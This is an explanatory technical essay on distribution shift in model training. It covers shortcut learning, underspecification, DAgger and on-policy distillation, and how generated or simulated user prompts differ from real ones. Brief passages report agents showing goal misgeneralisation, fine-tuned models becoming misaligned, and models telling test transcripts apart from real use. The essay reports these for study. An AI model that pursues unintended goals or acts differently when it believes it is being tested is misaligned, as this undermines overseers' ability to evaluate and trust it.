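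Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone gives an AUC of 0.861 without using the images. The system can also be identified from the images. Another network did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two training sites. Knowing the hospital system doesn't help distinguish X-rays within a single system, and there the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

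Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Models trained with a roughly tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two systems had a higher AUC on pooled test data than models trained with equal rates, but they did not have a higher AUC on data from Indiana.

The size of the drop in the main comparison is uncertain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval for the Indiana figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labelling methods also differed, since people labelled the Indiana X-rays while software extracted the other sites' labels from radiologists' reports. Pooling did no visible harm to performance in Indiana, where networks trained on one system alone scored 0.725 and 0.756, but it made the internal test greatly overstate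 how good the network was.

In the pooled data, the hospital predicts pneumonia, so the best possible model for that data would use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for a class of regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on held-out test data from the training distribution. Developers of chest X-ray models still often test only on data from the training population, according to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*.

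### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In other cases the shortcut neither raises nor lowers the score on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person is infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both $D=2$ with $\beta=0.6$ and $D=20$ with $\beta=0.15$. At the epidemic's peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second.

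Neural networks have far more unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on artificially corrupted ones:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
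| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images but differed much more on pixelated ones, and the small differences in ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would do better on pixelated images. Pretraining on a much larger image collection did not remove this variation. However, all 50 networks lost more than about 50 points on pixelated images, and the seed accounts for only a few of those points. Underspecification explains why the networks differ from one another, but it does not explain most of the average loss.

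Differences between rules that fit the same training examples can matter in practice. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for diabetic retinopathy with different seeds, and their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from training than on the standard test set. They also fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. Agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but the versions differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual shares of men and women in US occupations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. A team that trains one model and checks only its test score can't tell where that model falls in this range.

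### The coin at the end of the level

An agent's training can be consistent with more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

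Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, a gap that better obstacle avoidance might explain. The success rate alone would therefore have made the trained agent look partly competent at fetching coins, when it was good at something else.

This experiment used reinforcement learning, so the agent learned by trying actions and receiving a reward for reaching the coin, rather than from examples of the right action for each screen. The same ambiguity can arise in supervised training, because it requires only a training signal that is correct on every training input and two rules that do equally well by that signal. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, and a perfect player's recorded actions on those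 levels would also fit both rules.

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) covers any learned function from inputs to outputs. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. This excludes models that simply break down. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

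In "Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022), the clearest example without reinforcement learning uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2 it replied "What's 6?" The dialogues fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The prompt also told the model to give the answer once all values were known, but this instruction did not prevent the error.

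Sometimes the builders haven't decided which rule they want the model to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the builders cared about colour or shape, and the training examples don't distinguish the two because the target was always a yellow line.

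### Adding counterexamples and balancing groups

The most direct fix is to add examples on which the two rules disagree. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But no single percentage works for every task. In Waterbirds, 5% of the images break the correlation, but the network memorises them. In a maze where the reward was always near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the area where it could appear before the agent stopped relying on location.

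Teams can also make better use of the counterexamples they have. Importance weights have the weakness that a large network can fit every example anyway. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. Once a network fits every training example, no group has any loss left to reduce, so group DRO also needs something to prevent a perfect fit. With a strong L2 penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and fitted the majority instead.

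Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did at least as well with a cruder method in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total. The network trained on those images reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on the full dataset. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with the same approach by tuning carefully and choosing the best version by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Knowing the groups therefore mattered most when choosing between trained models. That knowledge required someone to suspect that the model might rely on the background,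 and to label it.

### Retraining only the last layer

The Waterbirds networks had already learned to recognise the birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues kept everything except the final layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. They fitted a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training mix, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops relying on a cue that usually works.

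This works only if the earlier layers contain the right features. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues joined each picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that predicted the label perfectly. The digit was so much easier to learn that a new final layer could not recover the vehicle type with high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

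Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *ExMap* includes tests on pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. An ordinarily trained model lost 8.2 points of accuracy when the background was unusual and 14.2 when the object was. Retraining the last layer to correct for the background but not the object cut the first loss to 0.3 but raised the second to 29.2. Correcting for both brought the losses to 4.6 and 5.4, but this requires knowing about both. *ExMap* proposes finding groups automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. On Waterbirds, this method came close to retraining with known groups, but on the cars it lost 30.7 points when background and object were both unusual, compared with 14.2 for retraining with known groups.

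Balanced groups can also contain variation that the group labels don't capture. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within a Waterbirds minority group, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

### Large pretrained models

Most of the results above come from networks that are small by current standards. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that broad pretraining makes shortcuts easier to remove but doesn't prevent them. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), an unmodified CLIP model scored 68.8% overall on Waterbirds and 22.4% on the worst group. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's internal representation of each image, without retraining the model, improved worst-group accuracy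 by 22.6%.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method for making CLIP's representations insensitive to the background. The method worked almost equally well whether 95% or 100% of the training birds matched their backgrounds. At 100%, the training set contains no counterexamples, and the ordinary ResNet-50 had fallen to 38.4%. Presumably pretraining had already taught CLIP to represent birds and backgrounds separately. Even so, the method's designers knew that the background was the feature to remove.

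Fine-tuned language models have a similar problem with cues that are much harder to name than a background. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as shortcut learning, in which the updates strengthen whatever correlates with the training responses, including a general tendency that the task doesn't need. Its method blocks new reliance on such a tendency without anyone having to label it first. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, it removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance.

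## When a model's own actions create inputs its training never showed

In the examples so far, the model's outputs did not affect its later inputs. If the pneumonia network misreads one X-ray, the error doesn't change the next one. But when a model steers a car or edits a codebase, each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next. Its deployment distribution depends on the model itself, so nobody can sample from that distribution until there is a model to run.

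Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate an expert's recorded actions, ignoring how the model's own actions affect its later inputs. The record covers only situations the expert reaches. A careful driver stays in the lane, so the record has few examples, if any, of a car with two wheels on the verge, and a model that drifts there has to extrapolate. This is covariate shift, and importance weighting can't correct it if the record has no such examples to reweight.

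### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a learner's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. On the expert's own runs, the learner would choose a wrong action at step $t$ with probability $e_t$, and the average of these probabilities is $e$. Until its first slip, the learner is in exactly the situations the expert would have been in, so the chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. In the worst case the learner never recovers and pays 1 for every step from then on, at most $T$ in all. The extra cost is therefore at most

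$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,T = T\cdot Te = T^2e$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the model can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

With $e = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and independent slips, the chance of at least one slip is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The bound is 100, which is uninformative because a 100-step run can't have more than 100 spoiled steps. If every slip is permanent, the learner spoils 37 steps per run on average. The quadratic growth is easier to see in shorter tasks, where doubling $T$ from 10 to 20 raises the average from 0.53 spoiled steps to 1.97, almost four times as many.

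A learner that can get back on course does much better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and measures $e$ in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task, giving the learner one more step adds at most $u$ times the chance of an error at that step. Going from $t=0$, where the expert does everything, to $t=T$, where the learner does, therefore adds at most $uTe$.

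If $u=1$, the bound in the example is 1 instead of 100. But $u$ depends on the task, and for a car beside a cliff it can be as large as $T$, which leaves the bound at 100. The 1% error rate in the first bound is measured in situations the expert encounters, while the 1% in the second is measured in those the learner encounters. A learner trained only on the expert's record may have an error rate far above 1% in the situations it encounters itself.

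### Labelling the learner's mistakes

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, lowers the error rate in the learner's own situations by collecting training pairs there:

1. The expert performs the task, and the team trains a first model on the record.
2. The team runs that model and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the expert would have taken.
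4. The team adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole set.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the model that does best in validation.

During step 2, the expert can also take over at random moments, less often with each round, so that a weak early model doesn't spend the whole run stuck in one place.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A linear model steered the kart from a small image of the screen. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the training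 data had no examples of getting free. DAgger gained less in handwriting recognition, where the model's previous output is only a small part of its next input, and accuracy per character rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced at least one model that does worse than the expert by at most $uTe_N$ plus a constant, where $e_N$ is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected. If no model in the class fits those situations well, the guarantee is weak. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$.

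DAgger also requires an expert who can label any situation on demand and a team willing to let a half-trained model act. A kart that falls off a virtual track does no damage, but a real car might. In the Mario experiment, good labels were easy to get because the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A human expert may be less reliable in situations that a competent person never gets into, so better input coverage could lower output fidelity.

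### When plain imitation is enough

The quadratic bound was long a main argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation often works better than the bound suggests. The bound takes the error rate $e$ as given, whereas they asked how many demonstrations a learner needs.

They worked with the chance $\rho$ that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. A run without a departure costs nothing extra, and a run with one costs at most $R$, the largest total reward that a run can earn. The expected loss is therefore at most $R\rho$. Training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss in SFT, reduces $\rho$ directly, because the sum of the losses over a run is minus the log of the probability that the learner takes all of the expert's actions. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies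 (rules for choosing actions), the expected loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $T$ enters only through $R$. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss grows linearly.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell. In the running example, a slip rate of 1% per step means that 63% of runs contain a slip. To get that down to 1% of runs, the learner needs a rate of about 0.01% per step, and both $T^2e$ and $R\rho$ then equal 1. The new finding is that reaching this accuracy takes no more demonstrations in a long task than in a short one, under these conditions:

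- The model class contains the expert's policy. If even the best model in the class errs at some rate per step, that error can still cost an amount proportional to $T^2$.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation. With an expert that acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, though it need not if the expert's random choices make little difference to the reward.
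- The model uses the same parameters at every step. If it has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$.

Under these conditions, no interactive method can do better than plain imitation across all problems, even where recovery is easy. But Foster and colleagues construct problems in which interaction helps a lot, such as one where the expert's first move is hard to imitate but a wrong first move is easy to correct. In their experiments, the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so the first condition held. The loss did not increase noticeably with task length in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex expert.

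Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that cannot represent the expert exactly. They proved that training with any objective of the next-token type can then produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length.

How the expert's work is counted also matters. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled situations. It proves that a version of DAgger with one label per round can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting labels suits an expert who is paid by the label.

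Robots are a harder case because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) reports that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. It also shows that plain cloning avoids this growth if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of inputs.

### Language models read their own output

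During SFT, a language model predicts each token of a response from the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$, which come from the recorded response. In use, the model generates those earlier tokens itself. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the model has a 1% error rate when given the correct previous item, the example's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items when the model is given its own previous prediction instead.

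An agent's actions also determine which tool results enter its input. If a coding agent opens the wrong file, that file's contents become part of its input, and a teacher that always opened the right file provides no examples of how to continue from there. This gap in coverage can affect the agent's safety behaviour as well as its skill.

Language models meet some of Foster and colleagues' conditions. A transformer, the usual architecture, applies the same parameters at every token. But a small student often can't reproduce a much larger teacher exactly, and teachers usually generate responses with some randomness. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether SFT on a teacher's transcripts is good enough, and experiments are needed to find out.

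### Grading the student's own attempts

Most of these experiments compare SFT with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own attempts token by token. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. SFT on a teacher's fixed transcripts is off-policy.) Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post by an AI company, names DAgger as an inspiration and describes the procedure. The student writes a response to a prompt. The teacher then reads it in a single pass, which gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each token the student chose. Each token earns the reward

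$$\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and an update makes tokens with high rewards more likely. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is +0.18. Averaged over the student's choices, the penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two models' distributions match.

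One of the post's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before. SFT on the teacher's correct solution would have given the student no practice at leaving that line of reasoning.

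This kind of grading needs the teacher's token probabilities, which many providers of commercial models don't reveal. A better teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

### Accuracy and cost compared with SFT

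Thinking Machines Lab started from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems, after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extending a trend line from 400,000 prompts, the company estimated that SFT would need about 2 million to reach the same score. On that extrapolation, on-policy distillation used 9 times less computation than SFT if the teacher's transcripts already existed, and about 30 times less if someone had to generate them. The company also quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers, who compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. Distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, and reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

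For agents, one bad early turn can ruin a long run. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small coding agents with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. In their version of DAgger, student and teacher take turns at random within a run, with the teacher's share shrinking over time, and the teacher supplies the training label at every turn. They tested the agents on 466 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified:

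| Training | Issues solved, 4B student | Issues solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

With 466 issues, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The half-point gap between SFT and on-policy distillation for the smaller student is two or three issues, so it means little. DAgger's lead over SFT is more convincing, at 4.4 and 6.4 points.

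Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. Under SFT, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10, as expected if errors compound. On-policy distillation started slowly because a weak student's early runs mostly fail, so the teacher grades situations with little chance of success. After 3,000 training samples, the student trained this way solved 13% of a 100-issue subset, compared with 20% for the one trained with DAgger.

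The teacher's labels can also be wrong. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger assumes the teacher is right at every step, although many of an agent's actions can be judged right or wrong only later. Its method finds and corrects the first error in a student's run, then lets the student continue. It keeps the correction only if the resulting run passes a check.

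Comparisons like these often change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied one factor at a time when training 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the training responses and 73% when the teacher did. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher favours, gave average accuracies of 71% to 73% across all settings, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%.

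The teacher's responses in these tasks averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to compound. On mathematics problems with responses averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once. On-policy students also scored 10% to 15% higher on an arithmetic task harder than the version they had trained on. The case for on-policy training is therefore strongest for long or unfamiliar tasks, and SFT may do just as well on short, familiar ones for less money.

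### Forgetting old skills and learning new facts

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised the score to 83%, and accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

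In self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher sees a worked example or a source text in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used this method to teach a model three skills one after another. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved on to the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and 4 times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did 7 points better. The student can also copy the teacher's habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when it has no text.

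To check whether a good teacher explained the gains, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a student on fixed responses from the same teacher. This student did better than one trained with ordinary SFT but worse than the on-policy student. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result on programming problems, where SFT on the teacher's successful answers taught the model less and made it forget more.

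Piskorz and colleagues, however, found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, the size of each parameter update. At a low rate, average scores on unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who had written the responses. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task was almost as high at the low rate as at the high one. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, so SFT at a lower learning rate might have caused less forgetting. A mathematical analysis, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), gives some support to both sides. It finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT on a single task, but attributes the forgetting of earlier tasks to SFT's tendency to overwrite what the model had learned.

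Two results on teaching models new facts appear to conflict. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned to perform a new skill correctly in more than 95% of attempts, but got no more than about 30% right when the answers required facts they lacked. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly and 98% of indirect ones, compared with 80% on both for SFT.

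The choice of loss may explain the difference. The first experiment used reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability, so training barely raises the probability of a fact that the student would almost never write. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice. Thinking Machines Lab draws the same distinction between the two losses, saying that SFT can make new tokens likely and reverse KL then selects among tokens the student already produces. Its mathematics experiment used SFT on 400,000 prompts before the teacher graded any of the student's own attempts.

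## How far training prompts differ from what users send

A team building an SFT dataset can have staff write the prompts, generate them with a language model, or collect them from users of an existing product. Collected prompts usually cover deployment inputs best, but a new product has no users yet, and privacy limits what a company can reuse from an old one. Teams therefore often write or generate prompts instead, and several studies from 2026 measure how much these differ from real users' prompts.

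Many of the studies take their real prompts from WildChat, a public dataset of one million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Users who accept such terms may avoid sensitive topics. Most of the conversations are also short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses a random sample of WildChat in which about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting.

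### Written and generated prompts

Prompts written for tests are easy to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. When the researchers kept the real users' messages and regenerated only the last reply, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% as tests, which suggests that it recognised the tests by their prompts. Prompts that staff write for SFT may be harder to recognise, because tests such as competition maths problems and coding benchmarks were not designed to look like chat.

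*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with real ones for a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot searches a faculty's web pages and documents and answers from what it finds. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from those documents, and 89 students supplied 322 more through a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical generated question was about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while one student wrote "Session end date?"

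The topics differed too. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. Three pages could answer 44.4% of the student questions that had an answer in the collection, while the top three pages for generated questions accounted for 15.1%. The generated questions drew on 165 pages and the students' on 53, partly because there were 11 times as many generated questions. No single page answered 49% of the students' questions, because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. Every generated question had an answer because the generator started from the documents. Fine-tuning a model on the generated questions would therefore give it no examples of asking for clarification or responding that the answer isn't in the collection.

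Kucia and Gawlik used the questions to test three search configurations, counting how often the right page was among the top five results. It was there for 82% to 90% of the generated questions and 53% to 55% of the students' questions. A rule that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as good as the best configuration. The configuration that scored highest on generated questions had no advantage on real ones and took eight times as long as the fastest. Students filling in a survey may write shorter questions than students who want an answer, so the gap in length might be smaller in logs from the live chatbot.

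*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares generated queries with real ones from the logs of the Danish national encyclopedia. Real queries averaged 7 words and generated ones 10 to 20, depending on the style. Hussain and Nielbo wanted to know how often a language model should rewrite or expand a query before the search. They conclude that generated queries suggest a need for this in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it, counting those for which ordinary search found nothing. The two percentages don't seem to use the same criterion. On generated keyword queries, the best method that used a language model found sources for at least 93%, 32.9 points more than ordinary search, so ordinary search found nothing for about 40% of them. The generated queries were therefore misleading, but by less than the comparison of 90% with 27.8% suggests.

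Both studies concern test questions, but a team that generated training prompts from its documents in the same way would get the same kind of long, evenly spread questions.

### Simulated users

In a longer conversation, the inputs also include what the user writes after seeing a reply. Developers often have a language model play the user to test and train assistants.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones from WildChat. For each conversation, a language model described how the user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors, grouped them into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. On their divergence score, 0 means identical distributions. Two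 sets of real users scored 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. The closest general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. On coding, it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike messages, and it added thanks, greetings and enthusiasm that real users seldom express. Some of this difference may come from the assistants, because WildChat's users were talking to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated users were talking to a much newer model that probably gave them more reason to express thanks.

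*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people who played airline and retail customers in the same 165 tasks, using the same assistant for both. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at once. When the assistant made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, while people pushed back. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The human participants were crowd workers following written instructions, so customers with a real problem might be even harder for the assistant to help.

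A simulator that does well in one setting can do badly in another. The 8-billion-parameter model humanlm-opinion came within 0.001 of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Mehri and colleagues' coding tasks but scored only 46.9 on the customer-service index.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the choice of user simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant, each with a different simulator, and 283 people then compared the results. The assistant trained with a model prompted to play a user beat the starting model in 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was instead fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, the assistant beat the starting model in 58% of comparisons.

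The team also ran more variants on WildBench, a benchmark made from WildChat conversations:

| Simulated user during training | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Model instructed to play a user | 55% |
| Same, but opening with a real user's message | 60% |
| Instructed model with varied personas | 61% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% |

WildBench is biased towards the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, because the simulator and the benchmark share a source, so the comparison by people is better evidence. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where success depends less on reading the user. Using a larger model did not clearly improve instructed role-play, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's win rate from 68% to 75%.

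The LessWrong post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes adding a generator of realistic prompts to Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in simulated conversations. Measured against WildChat, the generator made the first message more realistic but not the transcript as a whole.

### The MAUVE score

Average length captures only one difference between two sets of prompts. MAUVE, a score that researchers first developed to compare machine-written text with human text, covers more of them. To compare training prompts with deployment prompts, a program does the following:

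1. It uses a language model to turn every prompt into a vector, so that similar prompts lie close together.
2. It pools the vectors from both sets and groups them into clusters.
3. It counts what share of each set falls into each cluster.
4. It compares the two lists of shares.

Suppose that requests for image descriptions form one cluster, which holds 2% of the training prompts and 20% of the deployment prompts. The training set then has too little of something users often ask for. The opposite fault is a cluster that is large in training and almost empty in deployment. MAUVE takes account of both. If $P$ is the list of shares for training and $Q$ the list for deployment, the program forms blends

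$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$$

and measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each are from the blend as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The two distances trace out a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score near 1 means that the two sets fill the clusters in nearly the same proportions, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common.

The score can't predict whether a model will do worse on the new prompts, so measuring any drop in performance from the shift requires training some models.

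### The LENS study

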